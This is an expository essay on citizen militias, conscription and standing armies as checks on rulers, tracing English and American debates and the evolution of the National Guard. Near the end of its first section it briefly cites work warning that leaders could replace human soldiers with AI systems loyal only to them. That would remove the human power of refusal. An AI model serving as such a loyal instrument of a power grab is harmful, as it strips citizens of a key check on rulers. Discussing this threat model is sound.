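# Citizen militias and conscription as ways to keep armed force dependent on ordinary people

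## What is a citizen army, and how could it limit a ruler?

A citizen army is an armed force made up mostly of civilians who serve for a limited time, or for a few weeks a year, and otherwise hold ordinary jobs. The English county militias and the mass armies of the two world wars are examples. States have usually raised citizen armies to fight foreign enemies, but political writers have also valued them as a limit on rulers at home. A ruler needs thousands of people to clear a square or occupy a city, and if enough of them refuse, the order fails. This limit on the ruler is the power of refusal. The political case for citizen armies rests largely on the belief that this power is stronger when the people holding the weapons belong to the general public rather than to a separate military profession.

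### The main kinds of force

A militia is a force of civilians who train part-time and serve when the state calls them up. Switzerland has the best-known modern one. Under Article 58 of its 1999 federal constitution, the country organises its armed forces "in principle" as a militia. A standing army, such as the active-duty United States Army, is a paid, full-time force that a state keeps even in peacetime.

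Conscription is compulsory military service under law. Austria has it, and the governing coalition plans to lengthen the term from six months to nine, according to a July report (Murphy 2026, *Austria plans to extend military service in light of Ukraine war*). Universal service is broader and requires all or nearly all young citizens to serve, either in uniform or in civilian work. Pure examples are hard to find, but Switzerland comes fairly close for men. Under Article 59 of the Swiss constitution, every Swiss man owes military service, the state must offer a civilian alternative, and a man who does neither owes a tax. Service is voluntary for Swiss women.

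An all-volunteer force recruits only people who choose to join for pay. The United States has relied on one since 1973 but has kept the means to restart a draft. The government planned to start registering men under 26 automatically by December 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about the automatic system to register young men* (2026). A reserve consists of trained people in civilian life whom the armed forces can recall. Finland has fewer than six million people but a reserve of about 900,000 citizens and a planned wartime strength of 280,000, according to AFP's *Finland says to raise reservist age to 65* (2025).

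These categories overlap because "militia" and "standing army" describe what soldiers do in peacetime, while "conscript" and "volunteer" describe how they were recruited. Switzerland fills its militia by conscription. The National Guard, which is both the organised militia of the American states and a reserve of the federal army and air force, recruits volunteers. Many states mix full-time professionals and conscripts in one army.

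The military participation rate is the share of a population serving in the armed forces. Our World in Data's *Military personnel as a share of total population* (2026) tracks it by country back to 1816. *Drafting restraint* (Margulies, 2024) put the average across 177 states between 1816 and 2011 at under 1 per cent, and the recent American figure at about half of 1 per cent. Only eight countries ever passed 10 per cent. Switzerland was one of them, from 1940 to 1945, when it was surrounded by war and had called up its militia. Margulies's version of the rate counts only active-duty regular personnel, so it misses most of a reserve. On an ordinary day, it leaves out nearly all of Finland's 900,000 reservists.

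### Four ways a citizen army might restrain a government

People who defend citizen armies as a safeguard tend to have one of four things in mind, and they don't always say which.

A citizen army limits a ruler most directly when soldiers ordered against a crowd refuse to fire, because they have relatives in it or expect to be back among those people in a few months. Such refusal need not look like a mutiny. Pion-Berlin (2022), in *Military Dissent and Protest*, describes how armies that resist these orders may stay in barracks or avoid direct clashes with civilians. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over governments and economies, distinguishes between institutional discretion, as when commanders hold their units back, and the discretion of individual soldiers.

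A conscript army can limit a ruler partly because activists expect its soldiers to hold their fire. Cebul and Grewal (2022), in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, argue that activists can easily see whether an army drafts its soldiers and that they take conscription as a sign that the soldiers won't shoot. If so, nonviolent campaigns should start more often against regimes with conscript armies, and this could happen even where the activists are wrong about the soldiers. They may well be wrong, since Margulies and Johnson (2025), in *Divided loyalty*, found no evidence that conscription makes soldiers less likely to use violence against protesters.

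The same reasoning applies to coups, in which generals or other plotters give illegal orders against an elected government. In his report on the victory in the Second World War, George Marshall, the US Army's wartime chief of staff, warned against a large standing army at the disposal of "a group of schemers". He thought the citizen-soldier was the guarantee against such misuse of the army.

A different argument is that citizens who own weapons and know how to use them could resist a tyrant by force, or at least make tyranny risky enough that a cautious ruler would not try it. The restraint comes mainly from the ruler's fear of the population rather than from the soldiers' conscience. Armed resistance is harder than refusing orders, because a soldier can refuse by staying in barracks, while citizens who resist need arms that the government cannot easily collect, some training, and some way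 of acting together. Conscription provides the training but not necessarily the rest, since conscripts may have to hand in their rifles when their service ends.

A citizen army could also make leaders less willing to start wars, which would limit a government's conduct abroad more than its conduct towards its own people. The argument goes back at least to Immanuel Kant's essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant objected to standing armies because their constant readiness makes peace expensive and war easy to begin. He also held that common people oppose wars because they bear the burden of them. In the modern version, a draft puts many families at risk of losing someone, those families object, and leaders who fear the objection start fewer wars. Margulies notes good survey evidence that people in democracies are less likely to favour a war if they know that conscripts will fight it. The evidence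 that this opposition restrains leaders is much weaker, and Margulies's own statistical tests gave little sign that conscription does so.

The remaining argument is that a ruler who needs men to fight has to bargain with them, and they have often wanted the vote in return. Conscription resembles a tax taken in labour and danger instead of money, so the reasoning follows the familiar claim that taxation should bring representation. In the United States of the 1860s, for example, immigrants who had formally declared their intention to become citizens could gain voting rights, and they also became liable to the draft. The bargain should favour citizens most during a war, when the ruler asks most of them.

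A government might also widen the franchise after a war because it fears the large numbers of men coming home with recent military training, not because it thinks it owes them anything. The two motives would lead to somewhat different reforms. A government repaying a debt would give the vote to the groups that served, and would do so while they were fighting. A government that feared revolt would be under most pressure in the months after the fighting stopped, and its concessions might go well beyond the vote.

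This last form of restraint can also last longer than the others. Refusal protects people only while the ruler needs soldiers, but a right to vote, once it is in law, can remain after the army that won it is gone. Even so, people whose service the state no longer needs have one less thing to trade for further rights.

### Why one form of restraint does not bring the others

In these cases, having more citizens in uniform did not consistently mean more restraint on the ruler, so that restraint can't be judged by the number of citizens serving alone.

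North Korea and Eritrea both conscript their people and keep an unusually large share of them under arms, yet no one expects either army to stop the government from doing what it likes. The reason is probably that soldiers have to coordinate to refuse orders effectively. A soldier who refuses alone gets punished and changes nothing, but a thousand who refuse together may halt the operation, so each needs some confidence that the others will refuse too. A government can prevent that confidence from forming by planting informers in the barracks, posting conscripts far from their home districts, punishing the families of men who disobey, and keeping a smaller, better-paid force to watch the main army. It can do all this without shrinking the army, so the ruler still depends on many people collectively, but they have no usable way to turn that dependence into a limit on the ruler.

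American law contains the reverse case. Under the U.S. Code's *Militia* (2023) section, the militia of the United States consists of able-bodied men from 17 to 44 who are citizens or have declared that they intend to become citizens, and women who are citizens and serve in the National Guard. The National Guard and the Naval Militia form the organised militia. All other members belong to the unorganised militia, which eligible men join automatically at 17. Many of these men own guns, and they live in a free country. But membership gives them no unit, officer or training, so they would have to build an organisation from nothing before they could resist anyone in a coordinated way.

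A draft may do little to discourage a ruler from going to war if it takes few people, or mostly people with little political influence. Margulies gives Denmark as an example of a draft that took few people. Conscripts were important to the Danish army, since each intake added about half to its regular strength of some 8,400. But the draft took only about 6.5 per cent of the men in each age group, so most families had little to fear from it. During the Vietnam War, more than 57 per cent of draft-eligible American men legally avoided service. Black Americans were far less likely than others to get deferments, so the draft fell more lightly on families with better political connections, whose anger a president would have had most reason to avoid.

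Conscription alone is therefore weak evidence that a ruler is restrained. Each kind of restraint requires different conditions. Depending on the kind, soldiers must be able to act together, weapons and organisation must be outside the government's control, the burden of service must fall on people with influence, or the ruler must need service badly enough to grant rights in return.

### Restraint as a purpose and restraint as a by-product

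States have adopted citizen armies for different reasons, one of which was to limit the ruler's power. This was the aim of the English and American opponents of standing armies in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. They knew that professional soldiers usually fight better than part-timers, but many were willing to accept a weaker army for the sake of a safer constitution.

Most mass armies were raised for practical reasons rather than on principle. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and traced the growth of armies in the nineteenth century to the railway, which made it possible to move and supply huge numbers of men. They found little evidence that the French Revolution was a watershed in how much of the population states mobilised, although its ideal of the citizen in arms is often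 given the credit. Late in the twentieth century, weapons that could deliver explosive force precisely and from far away made mass armies less attractive. If this is right, governments raised the great conscript armies because winning wars took millions of people for about a century, and whatever restraint those armies placed on them was a by-product.

Recent changes and proposals in Finland, Austria and South Korea also respond to a foreign threat or a shrinking pool of recruits, not to worry about what the government might do to its own citizens. AFP reported that Finland is raising its maximum reservist age from 60 to 65 because of Russia and expects to have about a million reservists by 2031. Austria plans longer service in response to the war in Ukraine. In South Korea, where only men face the draft, the number of eligible young men is falling. *Should women serve?* (Park, 2026) describes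 how lawmakers there reopened the question in October of whether to draft women.

Countries can have mixed motives for keeping a citizen army, and Switzerland is hard to classify. Its constitution commits it to a militia as a matter of principle, which looks like a choice about power as well as defence. But Article 58 also gives the militia the task of supporting the civilian authorities against serious threats to internal security, so Swiss citizen-soldiers could in principle face the kind of orders that the theory of refusal is about.

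Restraining the ruler can be the purpose of a citizen army or a by-product of raising one to win wars. While wars need mass armies, both motives lead to the same policy, so the difference can go unnoticed for a long time. Once the military need fades, a government that kept a large force only to win wars will shrink it, weakening the check on power even if nobody decided to do so. A government that wanted the restraint for its own sake has a reason to keep paying for more soldiers than its generals ask for.

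Automation could now remove almost all military need for these people, perhaps to the point that *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns of, where leaders replace human personnel with AI systems loyal only to them. A state that values the restraint these people place on a ruler would then have to keep them by choice, because war would no longer require it to.

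## Why did English and American writers fear standing armies?

English and American opponents of standing armies were more afraid that professional soldiers would obey orders than that they would mutiny. They argued that a man who lived on army pay would do what whoever paid him ordered, and that a king with a few thousand such men could soon take whatever the constitution denied him.

These writers often called professional soldiers "mercenaries", even those who were local men serving their own king. Womersley (2020), in *Writings on Standing Armies*, notes that the term "standing army" changed meaning. Early in the seventeenth century, English writers used it for any army that a ruler kept together in peacetime. By the end of the century, they used it for a tax-funded army that a ruler could keep indefinitely.

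### Machiavelli on citizens, Harrington on land

The Italian city-states of the fifteenth century hired mercenaries to fight their wars, generally with disastrous results. Niccolò Machiavelli, an official of the Florentine republic, compared these states with early Rome, whose men had fought for it themselves. He concluded that a militia was always better than a mercenary army and was a sure sign of free government. On this view, people who paid others to defend them had put their ease ahead of their liberty and left themselves open to a tyrant.

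Womersley cautions against reading Machiavelli as a champion of militias made up strictly of citizens. The militia that Machiavelli helped raise for Florence drew heavily on peasants from the surrounding countryside, who were subjects of the city rather than citizens. His English admirers mostly took from him the simpler lesson that no state should let any of its people make war their profession.

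James Harrington, an English political theorist, argued in *Oceana* (1656) that military power should rest on "dominion", his word for ownership. Soldiers have to eat, he reasoned, and in a farming country their food comes from the land, so whoever owns most of the land can support the most soldiers and will sooner or later govern. He dismissed the idea of an army living on taxes alone as "a mere fancy". He compared such a tax to robbing orchards, because the trees grew in other men's ground and their owners would come to hate the thief.

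Within forty years, this part of the theory no longer held. During the Nine Years War against France, which ended in 1697, England kept an average of more than 76,000 soldiers and 40,000 sailors in service, according to figures that Womersley quotes. They cost nearly £5.5 million a year. Taxes raised about £3.6 million, and the government borrowed against future taxes to help cover the rest. A king could now maintain a large army without owning the land that fed it or letting his soldiers plunder the country.

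### The dispute of 1697 to 1699

William III regarded the peace of 1697 as a pause and privately meant to keep his army of at least 87,000 men for the next war with France. A coalition in Parliament wanted to disband it. John Trenchard opened the coalition's campaign that October with *An Argument, Shewing That a Standing Army Is Inconsistent with a Free Government*, which he wrote with Walter Moyle. It appears in Trenchard and Gordon's *A Collection of Tracts* (1751).

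Building on Harrington's idea, Trenchard held that the militia should consist of "the same Persons as have the Property". Such men could not help a king destroy the constitution without destroying their own estates and legal rights. Nobles and gentry would command, and landowners, their sons and their servants would fill the ranks, so the plan did not arm everyone. As a warning, Trenchard recalled the slaves of a French colony who killed their masters after being told to carry their weapons. He wanted to protect mainly the liberty of propertied men against the Crown.

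Trenchard's practical argument was that a small army could enslave a whole nation by acting before the people could organise. Supporters of the army thought that fifteen or twenty thousand soldiers were too few. Trenchard replied that Julius Caesar had seized Rome with 5,000, and that Oliver Cromwell, the general who ruled England in the 1650s, had left an army of only 17,000. England had few fortified towns, the king held those, and only he could call out the militia, so a few regiments could crush any resistance while it was still gathering.

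Trenchard proposed a militia of 60,000 men, with a third of them training at any time. He expected these men to refuse unlawful orders out of respect for the people who sent and paid them, and to whom they would return. He pointed out that during the Duke of Monmouth's rebellion in 1685, militia officers did not dare bring their men near the rebels for fear that the men would change sides.

But professional soldiers changed sides too, as much of James II's army did when it went over to William in 1688. Trenchard cited this as proof that hired men are fickle, but the defections also helped bring down a king he considered a tyrant. If paid soldiers had been as reliable a tool of oppression as he feared, James might well have kept his throne.

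Andrew Fletcher, in *A Discourse of Government With Relation to Militias* (1698), explained how kings had acquired standing armies. For about eleven centuries, European kings had depended on barons, who brought their tenants to war. Around 1500, printing, the revival of learning and the compass spread a taste for expensive living. The barons fell into debt and let their tenants pay rent instead of fighting. Kings then hired soldiers, at first only for emergencies. Gunpowder turned war into long sieges and the defense of frontier garrisons, which gave kings a reason to keep the soldiers permanently.

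Fletcher, a Scottish politician, thought a country was already a tyranny if nothing in its constitution could stop the ruler, even if he ruled gently. He didn't think control of taxation was enough to stop a ruler, because an armed man is "always master of the purse of him that is unarmed". He thought a militia could be a counterweight to the king only if local communities, rather than the king, chose, promoted and paid its officers.

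Fletcher's alternative was close to universal military service for men. Every young man would enter one of four camps, three in England and one in Scotland, when he turned 21. He would stay two years if he could support himself, or one year at public expense. Afterwards he would train with his neighbours fifty times a year for four hours each time, or 25 eight-hour days in total. Fletcher claimed this would cost the public little, but he counted food, clothing and weapons and left out the work the men would otherwise have done.

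Fletcher used the battle of Naseby in 1645 to show that beginners could beat veterans. Parliament's army had only nine officers with foreign experience, and most of its soldiers were London apprentices recruited two months earlier. The king lost despite having more than a thousand officers who had served abroad. The example is awkward for a defender of militias because Parliament's force was the New Model Army, a full-time paid army that later drove out the Parliament that had created it.

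Daniel Defoe, who later wrote *Robinson Crusoe*, took the king's side in *An Argument Showing, That a Standing Army, With Consent of Parliament* (1698). He defended a small force that Parliament would authorise for a fixed period, and at one point suggested about 6,000 men. He argued that England needed it because the best place to stop France was Flanders, before an invasion began. The king could not order the militia abroad, and Defoe thought it would be useless there anyway. In 1672 the French had taken some sixty fortified Dutch towns in six weeks, which left no time to raise an army from nothing.

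Defoe also argued that the militia writers contradicted themselves. If a small army could enslave England, then the militia was worthless and the country needed professionals to defend it, but if the militia was good enough to repel the French, it could also deal with a small army at home. Trenchard's point about timing partly answers this. The king would call out the militia and lead it against the French, but to resist the king, the same men would have to assemble without lawful orders and face troops already under arms.

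Defoe argued more convincingly that a militia was not safe in itself. He wrote that under the barons Fletcher admired, the common people had exchanged one tyrant for three hundred. He also recalled a disputed election of London's sheriffs in 1682, when a company of the city's militia, mostly Londoners, occupied the Guildhall and shut out citizens who had come to see their candidates sworn in.

Parliament largely sided with the pamphleteers who opposed the army. An act of 1699 cut the force in England to 7,000 men, all of whom had to be native subjects, so William lost his Dutch guards. But war with France resumed in 1702, and over the following years England kept an average of about 93,000 men in its army.

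### Control through pay and discipline

England settled on something close to Defoe's position, which already had a legal basis. Under the 1689 *Bill of Rights* in The Founders' Constitution, keeping a standing army within the kingdom in peacetime was "against law" unless Parliament consented. The rule did not limit the army's size or specify who should serve in it, and it did not cover Ireland.

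Parliament made its consent temporary by voting the money for soldiers' pay, usually for a year at a time, and by passing short-term Mutiny Acts, which gave officers the power to punish mutiny and desertion by court martial. The first Mutiny Act, in 1689, lasted only a few months, and Parliament then usually renewed the power for about a year at a time. A king who stopped calling Parliament would lose both the money for his army and much of his legal authority to discipline it.

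The argument for this control rested on money. Defoe pointed out that Charles I had dismissed an army raised against the Scots because he could not pay it, and that Charles II had let Parliament disband his for the same reason. He added that no English king had ever dared to collect taxes by military force. Trenchard was less confident because he thought an army could raise its own money. Soldiers might seize the treasury, which took in nearly three million pounds a year in revenue.

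James II kept a large army out of his ordinary revenue, as Defoe admitted, without any parliamentary grant for the purpose. Parliament's control of money therefore failed to restrain a king who had enough income of his own. Withholding pay could also provoke the soldiers. In 1647 Parliament tried to disband much of the New Model Army without settling its unpaid wages, and the army marched on London. After 1690, however, soldiers who seized a treasury would have found it hard to borrow on the government's credit. Lenders trusted a state whose Parliament reliably voted taxes, and they would probably have stopped lending to one under military rule.

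The legal control over discipline was the weaker of the two. The Mutiny Act lapsed for several years after 1698, and the army did not collapse. Parliament nevertheless still gives its consent, now through an Armed Forces Bill every five years, according to the UK's Ministry of Defence (2026). Documents for UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026) show that the two houses were still exchanging amendments to the latest bill in late November.

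### Adam Smith's defence of professional soldiers

Distrust of professional soldiers was still a respectable legal opinion in the 1760s. In a passage quoted in The Founders' Constitution's *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 12*, the jurist William Blackstone wrote that it was extremely dangerous in a land of liberty to make soldiering a separate profession. But Adam Smith argued in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776) that an advanced economy had little choice but to make it one.

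Part of his argument was that a farmer could go to war between sowing and harvest while his crops kept growing, but a smith or a weaver lost his whole income as soon as he left the workshop. As manufacturing spread and farming became more demanding, fewer people could take time off to train, and most of the population became unwarlike. Meanwhile the country grew richer and more tempting to invade. War had also become complicated enough to need specialists, like any other trade.

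Smith thought firearms had made skill with a weapon less important, because muskets narrowed the gap between a skilled man and a clumsy one. They also filled battles with noise, smoke and death from unseen shots, so armies now won by staying in order and obeying commands at once. Soldiers learned this discipline by living under their officers every day. A militiaman who answered to an officer once a week or once a month could not learn it as well. A militia could learn it over several campaigns, but by then, Smith said, it had become a standing army in every respect.

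Adam Smith agreed that standing armies had destroyed the Roman Republic and expelled an English Parliament. He thought the danger arose where generals had no stake in the constitution. If the sovereign commanded the army and the leading nobles and gentry were its officers, it could "never be dangerous to liberty". It might even help liberty, because a ruler with a dependable army could safely ignore insults, while one who feared that any riot could become a revolution would punish every complaint. According to AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Militias, Standing Armies, and National Defense*, Smith added in his lectures that Britain's army was less of a threat than most because the country had established its liberties first.

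Smith's argument is a strong answer to the claim that militias fight as well as regular armies, but a much weaker answer to the worry about power. Like Trenchard, Smith relied on putting force in the hands of men who already had property and authority. But he needed such men only as officers, and he wanted ordinary soldiers to obey instantly. That protects the constitution against an ambitious general. It does little for people whom the king and the gentry both want to suppress, because the habit of obedience that wins battles also makes soldiers less likely to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

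### The American compromise

Defoe's solution of requiring Parliament's consent had already proved inadequate for the American colonists. Parliament had consented to the British troops in Boston, but the colonists elected none of its members. The Declaration of Independence therefore complained of standing armies kept in peacetime without the consent of the colonists' own legislatures.

The Constitution of 1787 gave Congress the power over armies that Parliament had held. The president commands the army, but only Congress can raise and fund it. Congress may not vote money for the army for more than two years at a time. This limit does not apply to the navy, which was less useful for ruling people on land. The whole House of Representatives faces election every two years, which gives people a regular chance to vote out members who funded an army that voters dislike.

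The US Constitution splits control of the militia between Congress and the states. In the clause that Alexander Hamilton quoted in *The Federalist Papers*, essays he wrote with James Madison and John Jay to win support for the Constitution, Congress organises, arms and disciplines the militia, while the states train it and appoint its officers. This partly meets Fletcher's requirement that a ruler should not choose the officers. But Congress can also call out the militia to enforce federal law, put down insurrections and repel invasions. The president then commands it, so a federal tyrant could end up in command of the force that was supposed to deter him.

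The Constitution's critics, the Anti-Federalists, thought these protections were too weak, because a two-year limit would achieve little if Congress routinely renewed the money. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2016) recounts that George Mason of Virginia and others tried and failed to require a two-thirds vote in both houses to keep a standing army. They did get the Second Amendment, with its reference to a well-regulated militia, although American courts have since read it mainly as protecting an individual right. Mason also warned that Congress could destroy the militia by neglecting to arm it, and then tell the country that it needed a standing army instead.

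Hamilton replied in Federalist 29 that training every citizen to a high standard was unrealistic, because repeated drill would be a real grievance to working people and a heavy loss to the economy. He thought it would be enough to make sure most men had weapons and to assemble them once or twice a year, while a smaller select militia trained properly. The select militia would reduce the need for a standing army, and if the government raised one anyway, these citizens would be nearly its equal in discipline and able to resist it.

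Some Anti-Federalists thought the select militia was itself the danger. The pamphleteer who signed himself Federal Farmer expected it to consist of young men with little or no property, who would serve the government as an army while everyone else was left defenceless. Hamilton was right about the cost of training everyone, but the Federal Farmer saw that training fewer people would leave fewer in a position to refuse or resist, and Congress would decide how many were trained.

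### Madison's arithmetic

Madison, in *Federalist, no. 46* (1788), used numbers to argue that an armed population could resist. He asked readers to imagine the worst case, a federal government that completely controlled the largest army the country could support. By the best estimates, he wrote, no country could maintain more than one soldier for every hundred people, or one for every 25 men able to bear arms. Smith had reported the same limit of 1 per cent for modern Europe.

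Madison assumed that a standing army could be at most 1 per cent of the population, which for the United States meant 25,000 to 30,000 men. Nearly half a million militiamen would oppose it, outnumbering it by between 17 and 20 to one. His figures imply a population of 2.5 to 3 million, with between 625,000 and 750,000 men able to fight, so he was counting on between two-thirds and four-fifths of them to take part. The first census, in 1790, found about 3.9 million people, nearly 700,000 of them enslaved. An army of 1 per cent of that total would have 39,000 men, and the militia would outnumber it by about 13 to one.

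The assumption of unity matters far more than the exact population. Suppose half of the militia stayed at home and a fifth of the rest joined the federal side. About 200,000 men would then face 89,000, including the regulars, an advantage of little more than two to one. Madison knew that numbers were not enough, so he relied on the state governments to gather the men, appoint their officers and direct a common effort, an advantage he thought Europeans lacked. But he assumed the states would act together. In 1861 eleven states organised against the federal government in defence of slavery, and the others supplied most of the men who defeated them.

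Madison cited the recent victory over Britain as evidence that militiamen could beat regulars. George Washington, who had commanded in that war, had a lower opinion of them. In September 1776, after militiamen had left his army in large numbers, he told Congress that depending on them was "resting upon a broken staff". He complained that men fresh from home were frightened of battle, resented discipline and wanted to leave. He thought the lack of a standing army was an immediate danger, and that any danger from having one was remote. The University of Louisville's *On Standing Armies and Militias*, a guide to the Federalist essays, similarly concludes that Americans relying only on militias would not have won independence.

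Washington still wanted a militia. In 1783 he proposed a peacetime army of only 2,631 men, backed by a national militia in which the younger men would train more seriously. He objected to untrained men serving short terms much more than to the idea that citizens should serve.

### What depended on muskets and farms

Madison's ceiling of 1 per cent applied to countries where most people had to farm. Industrial states went far beyond it in the world wars, and the United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945, nearly 9 per cent of its population. The recent American peacetime figure, about half of 1 per cent, is within his limit, but changes in weapons have still given the government an overwhelming advantage over armed citizens.

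Madison could compare a militia with an army by counting men because a militiaman's musket was much like a soldier's. Trenchard assumed that men could learn to use their weapons in a few weeks. Artillery was already a problem for this view, and Smith noted that the cost of firearms favoured rich states over poor ones. Aircraft and armoured vehicles make counting men almost meaningless, because citizens do not keep them at home and a force that has them can defeat a far larger number of people with rifles. Holding a hostile city may still take many soldiers.

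Trenchard and Fletcher could accept a weaker army because they expected the fleet to stop an invasion, and the Atlantic gave Americans similar protection. Madison also expected voters to prevent a long military build-up. According to a commentary on *Federalist No. 46* on the website of the gun-rights advocate David Kopel, Madison was right about this for roughly a century and a half. The commentary also describes how Congress ended formal Southern resistance to school desegregation by cutting off education money to segregated schools. The result was good, but it shows how much the states had come to depend on the federal government, which Madison had expected them to resist.

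The concern about who pays and appoints soldiers depends much less on the technology of the time. Soldiers still have careers and families, and whoever controls their income has some hold over them. Parliament could use money to control an army because an army was a continuing expense. Charles I had to pay his soldiers every month, so he could not keep them for long without new funds. A force made up mostly of equipment already bought, with few wages to pay, could keep operating for much longer after a legislature refused it more money.

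## How did the American militia become the National Guard?

The federal government now pays for nearly all of the National Guard, which descends from the state militias that Madison expected to resist a federal army. The states gave up most of their control over it between 1903 and 1933, and got weapons, training and pay for their men in return. Nearly every white man had once had a duty to own a gun and turn out for drill, but this universal militia had collapsed long before 1903, leaving little of it for Congress to take from the states.

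### A duty that almost nobody enforced

Congress passed two militia laws in May 1792. One let the president call out the militia to repel invasions and put down insurrections. He could also use it to enforce federal law, but only after a federal judge certified that the courts and marshals could not cope, a safeguard that Congress dropped in 1795. In 1794 George Washington used this law to send nearly 13,000 militiamen from four states against people in western Pennsylvania who were violently resisting a tax on whiskey. Many of the resisters had organised through their own local militia companies too.

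The other law enrolled every free, able-bodied white male citizen from 18 to 44. Each man had six months to provide himself with a musket, a bayonet, two spare flints, a knapsack and at least 24 cartridges, or with a rifle and similar supplies. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990), a case about who controls the Guard, that Americans "virtually ignored" this command for more than a century.

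Congress had required militiamen to buy their own weapons but set no federal penalty for those who didn't. It left fines to the states, where the men who would have been fined elected the legislators and many of the militia officers. Poor men lost a day's wages when they attended a muster, while richer men could pay the fine and stay home. From 1808 Congress spent $200,000 a year on weapons for the whole militia, far too little to arm it. George Mason had warned that Congress might ruin the militia through this kind of neglect, but the states and the militiamen neglected it at least as much. Massachusetts ended compulsory musters in 1840, and several other states did the same within about a decade.

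By then the militia had already fought in the War of 1812, mostly badly. At Queenston Heights in October 1812, many New York militiamen refused to cross the Niagara River into Canada, saying they had no duty to serve abroad. They watched from the American bank as the British captured about 900 of their countrymen. In August 1814 a force made up mostly of militia fled at Bladensburg, and the British then burned the Capitol and the White House. Militiamen did much better behind earthworks and close to home, at Baltimore a few weeks later and at New Orleans in January 1815.

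The governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut, who opposed the War of 1812, refused President Madison's request for their militias. They claimed that a governor could decide whether there was an invasion or insurrection that justified the call. Madison had described this kind of state resistance in Federalist 46, and now it was directed at his own administration. In 1827 the Supreme Court rejected the governors' claim and held that the decision belonged to the president.

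### Force against enslaved people and strikers

In much of the South, the militia's most regular work was to keep people enslaved. Virginia's militia officers picked men from their companies for slave patrols, which rode at night, stopped Black people to check their passes, searched cabins for weapons and whipped those they caught. After Nat Turner's revolt in Virginia in 1831, militiamen and mobs killed dozens of Black people, many of whom had taken no part in it. The militia depended on ordinary white men, but their power to refuse did not protect Black people, because most of these men were willing to do this work and had an interest in it.

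As compulsory musters died out, volunteer companies replaced them. These companies chose their own members and often bought their own uniforms. In 1824, one New York unit took the name "National Guard" to honour the Marquis de Lafayette, who had commanded the force of that name in Paris. Other states later adopted the name.

The volunteers became much more important after the railway strikes of 1877. In Pittsburgh, local militiamen sympathised with the strikers and would not clear the tracks. The state brought in militiamen from Philadelphia, who fired on a crowd and killed about 20 people. State governments and businessmen then put money into drill halls and better-trained units. Pennsylvania sent about 8,000 Guardsmen to the Homestead steel strike in 1892, and the company was able to reopen its mill with replacement workers.

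In 1914, Colorado National Guard units attacked a strikers' camp at Ludlow, where about 20 people died, 11 of them children. Many of the men in these units were mine guards paid by the company. The units answered to a governor, as the militia writers had wanted, but they were no longer a cross-section of the community they policed.

### How control moved to the federal government

The war with Spain in 1898 exposed the weakness of the old militia system. Guard regiments differed widely in training and equipment, and because the law was unclear about service abroad, their members had to volunteer again as individuals. President Theodore Roosevelt called the militia law "obsolete and worthless" in 1901, and Congress replaced it in 1903.

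The Militia Act of 1903, or Dick Act, divided the militia into the National Guard and a reserve militia of all other eligible men, who had no training or duties in peacetime. In effect it created the select militia that Hamilton had wanted and the Federal Farmer had feared. The states received federal money and regular army instructors in exchange for organising their units like the army's, an arrangement Guardsmen had lobbied for.

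Congress had meant the new force to serve only at home, but in 1908 it allowed service abroad. When the army planned to use Guard units in Mexico, Attorney General George Wickersham advised in 1912 that this would be unconstitutional. The Constitution let Congress call out the militia for only three purposes, and he saw no way to pursue any of them in a foreign country.

The National Defense Act of 1916 got round this objection. It let the president draft Guardsmen into the army, and a drafted man stopped being a militiaman, so the limits on using the militia no longer applied to him. Every member had to swear obedience to the president as well as the governor. The Supreme Court upheld the draft in 1918. But the law did not provide for returning men to the Guard when they left the army, and the Court later said in *Perpich* that the wartime draft "virtually destroyed" the Guard as an organisation.

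Congress fixed this in 1933 with dual enlistment. Since then, anyone who joins a state's Guard has also joined the National Guard of the United States, a federal reserve force. A member on federal duty leaves the state force until that duty ends. Congress also told the army to keep units together where possible.

By 1986 the states had kept the appointment of officers and everyday training, but the federal government had most of the rest:

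| Law | Pay and equipment | Training | Officers | Call-up | Service abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1792 | Men buy their own weapons | States | States | President, for three purposes | None |
| 1903, amended 1908 | Federal money added to state money | States, with army instructors | States | President, at first for up to nine months | President from 1908, but disputed |
| 1916 | More federal money, including pay for drills | States, to federal standards | States, but candidates must meet federal standards | President can draft members into the army | President, once he has drafted them |
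| 1933 | Little change | Little change | Officers hold state and federal positions | President, after Congress declares an emergency | President, on the same terms |
| 1952 | Little change | Army can also train members on active duty | Little change | No emergency needed if the governor consents | Same, with the governor's consent |
| 1986 | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | Governor cannot refuse because of the place or purpose |

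In 1985 the governor of California used the power to withhold consent, which Congress had given governors in 1952, to stop 450 Guard members from training in Honduras. The governor of Maine soon refused a similar mission. At the time the United States was supporting rebels against the government of neighbouring Nicaragua. Congress responded in 1986 with the Montgomery Amendment, which barred governors from withholding consent to duty abroad over its location, purpose, type or schedule.

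Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota sued after the amendment stopped him from blocking a training mission to Central America. He argued that the Constitution reserves the training of the militia to the states. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents* defended the amendment as a use of Congress's separate power to raise armies. In 1990 the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the department. It said Guard members have a civilian hat, a state militia hat and an army hat, and wear only one at a time. A member wearing the army hat has temporarily left the militia, so the states' right to train the militia does not apply.

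The states' constitutional power over Guard members lasts only until the president lawfully orders them into the army. The Court thought the practical effect was small, because at most several hundred of Minnesota's 13,000 members would be away at once, and a governor could still object if their absence interfered with the response to a local emergency. Minnesota argued that this veto was nearly useless, since no governor could easily show that he needed a few hundred people while almost all the others were at home.

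Many states were content with the bargain. The attorneys general of 23 states joined the National Guard Association in supporting the federal side, while five backed Minnesota. The Court noted that the federal government already provided "virtually all of the funding", equipment and leadership. Few states would have wanted to replace that money with their own.

### Three kinds of duty

Guard members now serve in one of three legal statuses. On state active duty, such as after a flood, the governor commands them and the state pays. Under Title 32, the part of the U.S. Code that deals with the National Guard, the governor still commands but the federal government pays. Regular training falls under Title 32, as do some missions that the president requests and a governor may decline. Under Title 10, which covers the federal armed forces, the president commands and the federal government pays.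 Moving Guard members into this status is called federalising them.

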